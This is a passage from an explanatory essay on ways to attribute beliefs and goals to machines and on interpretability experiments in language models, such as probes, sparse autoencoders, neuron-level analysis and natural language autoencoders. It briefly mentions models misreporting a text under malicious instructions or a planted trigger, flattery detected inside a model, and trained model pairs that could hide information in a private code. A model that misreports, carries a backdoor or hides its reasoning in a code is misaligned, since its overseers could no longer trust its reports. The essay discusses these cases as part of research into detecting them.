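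Two interpretations from earlier are harder to choose between. In one, the device wants the door shut and trusts the sensor, while in the other it wants to push doors that are already shut and thinks the sensor is usually wrong. The two have the same structure and nearly the same length, and in both the device does what its beliefs and desires recommend. If charity requires only coherence and sensible choices, it doesn't decide between them. It would also have to favour beliefs that fit the evidence, as Lewis's principle does. And since the shortest algorithm may not be the most charitable one, someone has to decide how much extra length to accept for a gain in charity.

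The next step is to work out what the credences and preferences are about. In Ku's theory, sense data (the most basic states that the senses produce) refer to their own occurrence, and all other contents are logical and causal combinations of these. For the door device, the basic contents would be "signal 1 is occurring" and "signal 2 is occurring". The closest approximation to "the door is open" is something like "whatever usually causes signal 1 is present". This description refers to an open door if the sensor is on the door and a lit lamp if it is on the lamp, so the program needs a model of the world as well as the brain. But the description also fits the sensor's own circuits and whoever opened the door, since they cause signal 1 too. A person can combine many more sense data, and so could have a description that fits only the door. The device has just two signals, and it is doubtful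 that anything inside it expresses the idea of a cause.

Ku also wanted to know what people would value after reflection. The program takes many ways a person's values might develop and gives more weight to those that better satisfy the person's own standards for deciding what to value.

All this assumes unlimited computing power. When a reader doubted that anyone knew how to compute some of the steps, Ku replied that only calculating *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces some data, was impossible in principle, and that a finite approximation could replace it. Ku said the other steps could be computed but would take an absurdly long time. Ku had written automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, because code meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test. MetaEthical.AI is therefore best seen as a very detailed definition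 of what a person believes and values. Writing it as code was still useful, because Ku found that parts that had seemed straightforward needed more philosophical work before a computer could follow them.

### Updating and interpreting in either order

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, set themselves a smaller task. Instead of searching for the best interpretation of a machine, they check whether a proposed one is consistent. They need three things:

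- the rule by which signals change the machine's state
- an interpretation map from the machine's states to credences about some hidden fact
- a model that gives the probability of each signal if the fact holds and if it doesn't

We can get from the machine's present state to a new credence in two ways. We can let a signal change the state and then interpret the new state, or we can interpret the old state and then apply Bayes's rule to the signal. The interpretation is consistent if both ways always give the same credence.

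For the door device, the proposed map is p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where p is the credence that the door is open. In the model, the sensor is right 80% of the time. The device starts with x = 0, so p = 0.5.

| New report | New x | Update, then interpret | Interpret, then apply Bayes's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | 1.386 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8 |
| open | 2.773 | 1/(1 + 0.0625) = 0.94 | (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94 |
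| closed | 1.386 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | (0.94 × 0.2)/(0.94 × 0.2 + 0.06 × 0.8) = 0.8 |

The two columns agree for every x, because adding or subtracting 1.386 multiplies or divides the odds by 4, just as Bayes's rule requires.

Not every model passes, so the device's rules limit what it could believe. Suppose we say the device thinks its sensor reports "open" 90% of the time when the door is open and 30% of the time when it is closed. An "open" report should then multiply the odds that the door is open by 3, and a "closed" report should divide them by 7. After one of each, the odds should be 3/7 of what they were, but x is back where it started. We also can't say the device thinks the door has a 10% chance of moving between reports. If it did, the later of two conflicting reports should count for more, but x is the same whichever came first.

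The test doesn't determine what the belief is about. The calculation used only the numbers 0.8 and 0.2, so it works equally well for any other yes-or-no fact paired with a sensor that is right 80% of the time. We could interpret x as a credence that a lamp is on, or that it is raining in Lisbon. The sensor needn't exist, because the test doesn't depend on the machine's actual surroundings. Virgo and colleagues intended this, since they wanted to allow for a machine that reasons correctly from false assumptions.

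The rules also don't determine what accuracy the device's model assigns to its sensor. The map p = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) gives a credence of 0.94 after a single "open" report, and it is consistent if the model treats the sensor as right 16 times in 17, or about 94% of the time. A consistent map exists for any accuracy above 50% and below 100%.

Virgo and colleagues describe a slightly different machine, which counts the two signals separately and can be interpreted as answering either of two questions. We can interpret its counts as beliefs about how often each signal occurs in the long run. We can also subtract one count from the other and interpret the difference as we did x. Suppose the machine has received 60 reports of "open" and 40 of "closed". On the first interpretation, it estimates that about 60% of reports are "open" (if it began by treating every percentage as equally likely). On the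 second, it believes the odds that the door is open are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, to one. A person might begin to doubt the sensor, because an 80% sensor should have produced nearer 80 reports of "open", but on the second interpretation the machine can't. Both interpretations are consistent. Virgo and colleagues say that we can't choose between such interpretations on the basis of a machine's internal dynamics, but they leave open whether we could do so on the basis of its designer's intentions or its evolution.

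Noise is a problem for the exact version of the test. For a machine with finitely many states, the result depends only on which changes of state are possible, not how probable they are. If every state can lead to every other state whatever the signal, the only consistent interpretations are trivial ones that assign the same credence to every state. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a random jump to any state would therefore rule out all nontrivial interpretations. Neurons are noisy, so applying the test to brains would require a version for approximate reasoning, which Virgo and colleagues expected could be found.

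*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects these maps to an older principle in control theory, roughly that a successful controller must contain a model of what it has to cope with. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) uses a similar kind of map without probabilities, and treats the choice of map as the observer's, not the system's. The agent's beliefs needn't be about the environment it is actually in. Some trained transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain geometric patterns that look like such maps.

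### Adding a goal

A machine that only updates credences has no goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals by asking whether the machine's actions are the best way to achieve a proposed goal, given the credences we have attributed to it. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent has to act without seeing everything that matters.) The door device passes this test if we say it wants the door shut, but it also passes under both rival interpretations given earlier. The test excludes many combinations of beliefs and goals, but it can leave more than one.

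We could also consider only a system's behaviour and ignore its internal states. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) assume that we know how a system would respond to any series of inputs. They then look for every imaginary environment, with some event defined as success, in which no other behaviour would have a better chance of succeeding at least once. Each such environment, together with its success event, represents a set of beliefs and a goal that we could attribute to the system.

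Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, although it may be trivial. If a system's behaviour involves no randomness, there is even an environment in which that behaviour is the only best choice, because any departure from it makes success permanently impossible. For the door device, this would be a world in which it fails unless it pushes exactly when there have been more reports of "open" than of "closed". *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper, gives the proofs. McGregor and colleagues doubt that an interpretation constructed this way would ever be useful, and say that their framework can't yet identify which interpretations are better.

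McGregor and colleagues also identify a complication in reading beliefs from behaviour. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at its first attempt, but never finds out whether it did. If it succeeded, action A would now bring a second success. If it failed, only action B would bring a first one. The agent wants to succeed at least once, so it should choose B, since its choice matters only if it has failed. An observer might conclude that the agent believes it failed, even if the agent knows it probably succeeded. They show that we can always attribute beliefs that change by Bayes's rule, as long as the agent also reasons at each step as if it hadn't succeeded yet. These beliefs can be quite different from an accurate estimate of the agent's situation.

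### Agents and devices

If every system can be interpreted as having beliefs and goals, we need a way to tell when that interpretation is better than a mechanical description. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) compare two hypotheses about a system, that it is a *device* that follows a table of responses or an *agent* that pursues a goal. They observe the system's inputs and outputs and calculate how probable the outputs would be under each hypothesis. Starting from even odds, they then use Bayes's rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

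They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device looked up each move from its last move and the type of cell in front of it. An agent headed for one of the balloons by a shortest route, but made mistakes at some unknown rate. The odds below are calculated from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
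|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

These results seem sensible, but they depend on how the researchers defined an agent. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description is favored by hundreds of trillions to one if agents can change their goals, but the device description is favored by about a trillion to one if they can't. The device description was also favored when the triangle followed the walls, but the researchers hadn't included keeping close to walls among the four possible goals.

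Adding more goals isn't a complete solution. McGregor and colleagues have shown that any deterministic behaviour is optimal for some goal, so complicated goals would need a lower probability. Orseau and colleagues suggest setting each goal's probability by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and doing the same for devices. But a device's program could contain a complete agent plus code to run it, so the agent description could never be shorter than the device description by more than the length of that code. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run.

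The test is less useful for very simple systems. Describing a thermostat as following a rule is about as easy as describing it as keeping a room at a certain temperature, and the same is true of the door device. The test is more useful for a system like AlphaGo, which learned to play the board game Go. A mechanical description of its network would be a huge list of connection strengths, but we can describe it very briefly as wanting to win. In the grid experiments, the researchers assumed that agents knew where everything was, so they inferred goals but not beliefs.

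### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. The paper objects that the previous test, which considers only what a system does, might mistake a rock for an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does exactly what it would do if it wanted to stop the water. It fails the new test because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

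Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If we instead put the cheese usually on the left, and let the mouse learn this, it will start to choose left. It will also do this if the ice becomes so bad that it usually slips.

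We can then find out whether the mouse cares about its position or only about the cheese by arranging for it to get the cheese equally often wherever it goes. If the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It takes the results of experiments that change each variable, and each rule connecting the variables, while holding the others fixed. It then produces a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions and goals belong together.

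The diagram is provably correct under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose what is best for them and can respond to each change. An agent that consistently chose what it valued least would therefore appear to have the opposite goal, so the procedure avoids the ambiguity between planners and rewards by assuming rationality. The experimenter must also be able to make all the relevant changes and must include the right variables. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the algorithm can't identify it as the mouse's goal.

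The door device fails this test on its own. If we reverse its motor so that pushing opens the door, it will go on pushing whenever x is above 0. Kenton and colleagues say the same of an ordinary thermostat, which wouldn't adapt if its heater began to cool the room. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reason similarly that when a network is trained by reward, the training process is an agent, but the network usually isn't one once its connection strengths stop changing.

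The goal we find can change if we include the process that made the system. The factory described earlier wires up devices at random and copies the ones in houses with the lowest heating bills. If the devices' motors worked in reverse, the factory would copy devices with a different response. If heating bills no longer depended on doors, it would stop favouring devices that shut them. By this test, the factory's goal is low bills, and shut doors are only a means. We would therefore have to decide whether to interpret the factory or the device before identifying its goal. This choice matters less for a system that can itself learn about the change. A person told that a button now did the opposite would stop pressing it, and a language model that did the same after reading a message would pass the test without further training.

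### How much a variable tells us

The proposal in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* is easier to apply. Armstrong counts a variable as a symbol for a feature of the world in a given set of situations if it predicts the feature well in those situations. One measure of this is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the variable reduces our uncertainty about the feature. If doors are open half the time, we start with one bit of uncertainty about whether the door is open. After one report, x provides 0.28 bits of information about this, and after three reports, 0.59 bits.

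The result depends on which situations we include. Suppose that half the time someone has moved the sensor to a lamp unrelated to the door. If we know x but not where the sensor is, a single report now gives us only 0.07 bits about the door. Wherever the sensor is, x still predicts the majority of the reports perfectly. Under Armstrong's proposal, representation is a matter of degree and a variable can be a symbol for more than one thing, so we don't have to say that x represents only the reports.

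Armstrong also compares the thermostat with a person trying to report the correct temperature and with an ideal robot. Unlike the thermostat, they can move a thermometer out of the sun. If a clever opponent tampers with the evidence, the person's estimate eventually fails too, and in some situations even the robot's does. Another of Armstrong's examples is the feeling of being hot, which predicts temperature poorly because a fever or coming in from the cold can mislead us. Yet our concept of temperature developed from that feeling, so a concept can originate in a state that no longer tracks it very well.

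A reader objected that the proposal assumes what it should explain, because it begins with variables. Armstrong acknowledges that the proposal takes the variables as given, and leaves open how to find them in a brain or how to deal with false beliefs. To find the variables, we would have to decide which combinations of neurons to treat as one variable, and a complicated enough combination might predict almost anything in a limited set of situations.

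### When two minds must share a concept

So far we have interpreted one system at a time. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two minds that make the same predictions must also have matching concepts. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observations. Both explain the connection between the observations by a *latent variable*, something they don't observe directly, but these variables may be different. Quine's argument about "gavagai" suggests that agreeing on every prediction doesn't guarantee that they have the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell found conditions under which we can nevertheless translate Bob's variable into Alice's:

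- *Mediation*: Once we know the value of the latent variable, neither observation tells us anything more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: Each observation on its own is enough to determine the value of the latent variable.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Temperature is an example. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated regions have the same temperature, so we can find it from either region. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region doesn't help us predict the motion in the other.

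If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's meets at least the mediation condition, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. Both observations contain the value of Alice's variable, and all the information they share has to go through Bob's variable, so this value must too. This guarantee requires the redundancy condition, which is that each observation determines Alice's variable. Bob could use either observation as his latent variable, because once he knows one, he can't learn anything more about it from the other. Alice's variable can therefore be worked out from whatever Bob uses only if it can be worked out from each observation alone.

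Suppose the observations are two batches of reports about a door that doesn't move, and Alice's variable is whether the door is open. Mediation holds exactly because the sensor's mistakes are independent. If each batch is a single report, redundancy fails badly, since one report leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the door. With 25 reports in each batch, one batch leaves only about 0.002 bits. The theorem also covers approximate cases like this. If Bob predicts the reports as well as Alice does, and his latent variable explains how the two batches are connected, we can almost always work out from that variable whether Alice thinks the door is open.

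Sometimes translation is possible in only one direction. If Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times, the same side will come up more often in both batches unless the coin is nearly fair. Someone who thinks in terms of the coin's exact bias can work out which side that is, but someone whose only concept is "mostly heads" or "mostly tails" can't work out the exact bias.

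These results don't completely solve Quine's problem. If Bob thinks the reports are about a lamp, he can make the same predictions as Alice, and the theorem then matches her "open" with his "on". The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that the two variables are about the same thing. Richer observations would help, for example if Alice and Bob both walked over to look at the door, but we would then have to assume that they were looking at the same door. The theorem also treats "a rabbit is nearby" and "attached rabbit parts are nearby" as equivalent, because each variable determines the other.

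It also requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into separate observations and on how probable those observations are. A person and an AI system that predicts much better than the person wouldn't agree on the probabilities. In many cases there is no natural latent, even approximately. Still, Wentworth and Lorell have some evidence that minds share many concepts in practice. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. Researchers can also combine parts of separately trained neural networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways.

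### Human choices and logical syntax

Every one of these procedures requires someone to make a choice that the mechanism itself doesn't settle.

| Procedure | What it tries to find | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| MetaEthical.AI | Beliefs, goals and what they are about | A standard of charity, and how to weigh it against simplicity |
| Interpretation maps | Beliefs, and goals in later versions | The map, the hidden fact and the model of the signals |
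| Agent-or-device test | Whether a system has a goal, and which | The possible goals and their starting probabilities |
| Changing what actions do | Decisions and goals | The variables, and whether to include the process that made the system |
| Empirical grounding | What a variable tracks | The variable, the feature and the situations |
| Natural latents | Concepts that two minds share | How to divide the world into observations |

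Some of these choices are easier to defend than others. We can list the situations where we intend to use an AI system and measure how well one of its variables tracks something in them. Two people who choose different situations may get different answers, but each can check the other's. It is much harder to see how they could settle a disagreement about how much simplicity to give up for charity.

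None of the procedures requires a system's states to be sentences. Interpretation maps assign a credence to a whole state, natural latents are variables, and the two tests for agents need only behaviour or the results of experiments. We could therefore apply them to systems with an informal syntax. Ku's program comes closest to needing a logical syntax, because it builds contents by combining them logically and causally. Applying it would require finding something in the brain that corresponds to each part of a combination, although this could be a pattern spread over many neurons.

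McGregor and colleagues' framework does not use sentences to describe beliefs, so it can't distinguish beliefs that are true in exactly the same situations. A map from states to probabilities of situations can't either. McGregor and colleagues point out that someone may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits but not that squaring the number of biscuits gives 49, though both are true in the same situations. The beliefs that a triangle has equal sides and that it has equal angles are another such pair.

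## What experiments on neural networks show

Nobody has run Ku's program on a brain, but researchers can record and change every number in an artificial network. They have begun to search trained networks for beliefs and goals. Chalmers proposes judging their progress by how close they are to producing a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes. During a game of chess, the log might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 would win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

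No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that the door is open arguably also believes that the door is open or the Moon is made of cheese, and such beliefs are endless. Chalmers would therefore settle for a log of the attitudes that are active or important. Even a short log is hard to produce, because it has to distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans", and expecting a war from wanting one.

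We can assess the evidence for each entry against the information and use conditions, but some experiments test only one of them. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They scrambled the activity that the tower's name produced until the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activity piece by piece. Restoring certain activity in the middle layers brought "Paris" back. After they changed connection strengths there, the model produced text that placed the tower in Rome, including advice to fly there to see it.

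Chalmers points out that this method identifies a belief almost entirely by its effects, so it tests how an internal state is used and not what information it carries. The new belief also did not carry over to every related prompt. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower", although someone who believed the tower was in Rome would. And the researchers had to choose each proposition in advance, so the method could check an entry in a thought log but not discover one.

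### The board in an Othello network

Most experiments start from the information condition. A *probe* is a small program that learns from labelled examples to predict a fact from a network's activity. The best-known probe experiment used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a disc changes colour when the opponent's discs trap it in a line.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves from 20 million games of Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to continue almost every game with a legal move. They then trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares. On an untrained network with random connection strengths, the same kind of probe misclassified 26%. This comparison matters because the moves determine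 the position, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board by itself.

They tested the use condition by changing the network's activity until the probe decoded a different disc on one square. If the network was using this information, its next moves should be legal on the altered board. Its predictions of which moves were legal on that board averaged 2.7 errors without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game.

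The probes in this experiment were non-linear. Linear probes, which use weighted sums, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. Later the same year, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why the linear probes failed. The network predicts moves for both players, so each prediction depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let s be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. A disc is black when m × s is 1, and no weighted sum of m and s can reproduce this product. When Nanda and colleagues changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "theirs", linear probes worked almost perfectly. This result is a better reason to prefer linear probes than simplicity alone. Linear probes also avoid the theorem that unrestricted non-linear maps can find any algorithm in a network.

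So the state of the board meets both conditions, but the researchers had to supply the squares and the categories, and the first categories they tried did not match the ones the network used. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) later gave Othello networks some further training on a new task, reconstructing the whole board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the real ones. A network can evidently contain enough information for a probe to recover the board, but still rely mainly on which moves are legal when it learns a new task.

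### Truth and the word "not"

For a language model, we would like a probe that works for any proposition. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on language models' activity as the models read true and false statements about subjects such as cities and animals. The probes correctly classified 71% to 83% of statements about subjects they had not been trained on, depending on the model.

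Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes of this kind on statements containing "not", and found that they often did no better than guessing. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model's activity includes two numbers:

- t is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false.
- u is the same as t for ordinary statements, but has the opposite sign for statements with "not".

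If all the training statements are ordinary ones without "not", t and u are always equal, so the training data can't determine how much weight a probe gives each. Suppose the probe adds them and answers "true" if the total is above 0 and "false" if it is below 0. For the false statement "Paris is not in France", t is −1 and u is 1, so the total is 0 and the probe gives neither answer. If it gives u more weight than t, it gets every statement with "not" wrong. Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) found two directions much like t and u in several language models. A probe trained on statements both with and without "not" can separate t from u.

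This is the same problem as Armstrong's black cats and white dogs, with truth in place of cats. New examples can solve it for "not", but some other property may still go along with truth in all the examples we have tried. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels by searching for a number that behaves like a probability, in that its values for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe could satisfy this requirement almost perfectly and still be poor at recognising truth. Many properties besides truth satisfy it. One example is being widely accepted, if most people accept either a statement or its negation.

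There is also evidence that models use the information probes find. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) changed a model's activity along a direction that separated true statements from false ones, and the model then treated false statements as true and true ones as false. But a probe trained on labelled statements learns to detect what the people who labelled them consider true. A thought log has to record what the model considers true, and the labels would be wrong for that purpose wherever the model is mistaken.

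### Credences as points in a triangle

Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) looked for credences instead of yes-or-no beliefs, in a setting where they could calculate what the credences should be. A three-way version of the door device illustrates the idea. Suppose a coin is in box A, B or C, and each signal names the right box 80% of the time and each wrong box 10% of the time. If we start with equal credences, the signal "A" changes them to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the signal "B" follows, they become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. We can draw every such set of three credences as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one box.

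Shai and colleagues used a source that switched at random among three hidden states between signals. For some sources like this, the credences an ideal reasoner could reach form a fractal when plotted as points. The researchers trained a small transformer only to predict the next signal, then looked for a linear map from its activity to the ideal credences. The mapped activity reproduced the fractal. In another experiment, the network's activity distinguished histories that called for the same prediction about the next signal but different predictions about later ones, so it represented more than predicting the next signal required.

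This is an interpretation map of the kind Virgo and colleagues defined, and nobody designed the network to have one. The match by itself tests only the information condition. Mateusz Piotrowski, Shai and others (2025) later studied how transformers produce these patterns, and found that their design makes them update in a restricted, parallel form that approximates Bayes's rule. This connects the geometry to the network's processing, which makes the geometry harder to dismiss as a by-product.

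The researchers wrote the source, including its hidden states. If a different hidden mechanism had produced the same signals, training would have produced the same network. The experiment therefore shows that the network's activity is organised as credences about something with a certain structure, but we need to know the network's history to say what that something is.

### Who lives where

None of these experiments shows how a model combines concepts into a new proposition. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) used *propositional probes*. As Chalmers describes them, one probe identifies names in a text, such as Greg, another identifies countries, such as Italy, and a third determines which name goes with which country. The result is a proposition such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

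The third probe relies on a part of the activity in which a name and its country have similar values. In a simplified example, Greg and Italy might both have the values (1, 0) there, while Laura and France both have (0, 1). Multiplying the values position by position and adding the results gives 1 for Greg and Italy but 0 for Greg and France. As in Smolensky's method, a fixed calculation can recover who goes with what, though his method combined Ann and Bob in a single pattern.

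The probes were trained on simple, repetitive sentences, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. There is also evidence that the model uses the values that link names to their attributes. When Feng and Jacob Steinhardt swapped these values in earlier experiments, the model swapped its answers too. The probes still recovered the right propositions when malicious instructions, a planted trigger or gender bias led a model to misreport a text. The model seems to have represented that Greg lived in Italy without using this in its answer, which would meet only one of the two conditions.

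Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) later found that tracking pairs by their position in a text becomes unreliable as the number of pairs grows, and that language models then also use other mechanisms. The probes detect that Greg and Italy go together, but the experimenters supply "lives in", because countries in their experiment were always places where people lived. A text about Greg's fear of Italy might link the two in the same way.

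### Features or neurons

A thought log would need a way to find concepts that researchers had not chosen in advance. One popular tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to translate a model's activity into a very large number of new units and to rebuild the original activity from them. Almost all of these units are zero at any moment. In 2024 Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder with 34 million units to Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit became active for both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified that unit, the model kept bringing up the bridge. The unit meets both conditions fairly well, although other bridges also activate it.

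Chalmers notes that another unit, for sycophancy, became active when the model was flattering someone. But people can flatter without thinking about flattery, so this unit might reflect the model's behavior rather than a concept it was using. Language models write most of the labels after reading examples of what activates each unit. These labels can mislead, because automated tests have given similar scores to units from trained networks and from networks with random connection strengths.

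Researchers built these tools because a network's neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons don't. He treats a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity as two separate *poles*. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These percentages depend on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one job.

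The most famous supposed counterexample was a neuron in an image model that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it too, while a dobermann's face doesn't. This is the disjunction problem in a real network. We can always describe the neuron as representing "cat or car", but "pointed" is a better description if it correctly predicts how the neuron responds to new pictures.

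Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions in this way on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. To test how well a description captured a neuron's effect on the model, the team replaced the neuron's strong activity with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

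The team also found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they studied on each token and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Short descriptions of what each neuron does are useful, but a list of 286,000 of them would not explain why a model chose a word.

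Sparse autoencoders are not clearly better in this respect either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as the units of sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace the causes of a model's outputs.

Another way to decide what a neuron represents is to look at its effects. Shone and Dunlap did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), part of a research programme at Anthropic. In the model Llama 3.1 8B, they found a neuron that is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, so its role in the model is quite simple, even though the inputs that activate it seem unrelated. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer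 of the cases they sampled.

Shone and Dunlap's results also bear on the older experiment by Ramsey, Stich and Garon, who could not find the belief that dogs have fur in any particular group of connections. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so facts are spread across many neurons. But those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a belief can evidently be spread out and still be made of parts we can interpret.

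Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look mixed. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi criticizes enthusiasts for comparing the 90% figure with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's own project had interpreted in 2023, since the models and methods differ. A recount on the older model, GPT-2 XL, allows a fairer comparison. Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times. This is still a very large improvement, and much of it comes from better tools.

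Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. A neuron for pointed objects might also contribute to a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. As with *kill* and *humans*, neither neurons nor sparse features show how the concepts combine, or whether the result is a belief or a goal.

### Words a model is ready to use

Two methods from 2026 produce readings in ordinary words without a separate probe for each concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by researchers at Anthropic, introduced the *Jacobian lens*. The lens measures how much a small change in a layer's activity would make the model more likely to produce each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later. It averages this effect over 1,000 texts, so it finds words that the activity generally prepares the model to produce,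 even if the model doesn't produce them this time. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the lens displayed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the reply.

The lens is based on the use condition, since it defines what activity represents by the words it tends to lead to. This definition doesn't settle whether the activity has other uses. Hugging Face's *J-Space* discusses an experiment in which an intervention disrupted a model's explicit reports and flexible reasoning about Spanish, but left its automatic processing of the language intact. A conceptual-role theorist would expect a belief to support all three together. If some can be disrupted without the others, there may be no simple answer to whether the model still believes that the language is Spanish.

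The lens also gives noisy readings in early layers and covers only words that are single tokens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes it as an imperfect approximation and expresses doubt that models always do their thinking in the part of their activity that it reads. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to positions in the training texts that distort the average. A version of the lens that mostly discards these positions finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but it still produces a list of words, and a person has to guess the proposition from them.

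### Turning activity into sentences

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together to describe the original model's activity in whole sentences. The first copy receives the activity at one token and writes a description of it. The second is trained to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction closely matches the original activity.

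The score for the match between the real activity and the reproduction is 1 − R/V, where R is the average squared distance between the two and V is the average squared distance between the real activity and its overall mean. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and a perfect reproduction would score 1. The finished pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score shows that the descriptions carry information about the activity, but the two copies could also get a high score by using a private code. Early on, some pairs did produce garbled text while their scores went up. The team prevented this by first training both copies on another Claude model's summaries of texts. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, and the second copy still reproduced the activity nearly as well. No one labelled individual beliefs, but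 the summaries gave the pair an initial connection between activity and English, which later training only had to preserve and refine.

The descriptions contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from a description also tended to harm the reproduction more than deleting a false one. The team could check only claims about the text, because they had no comparable source for checking a claim about the model itself, such as that it suspected something.

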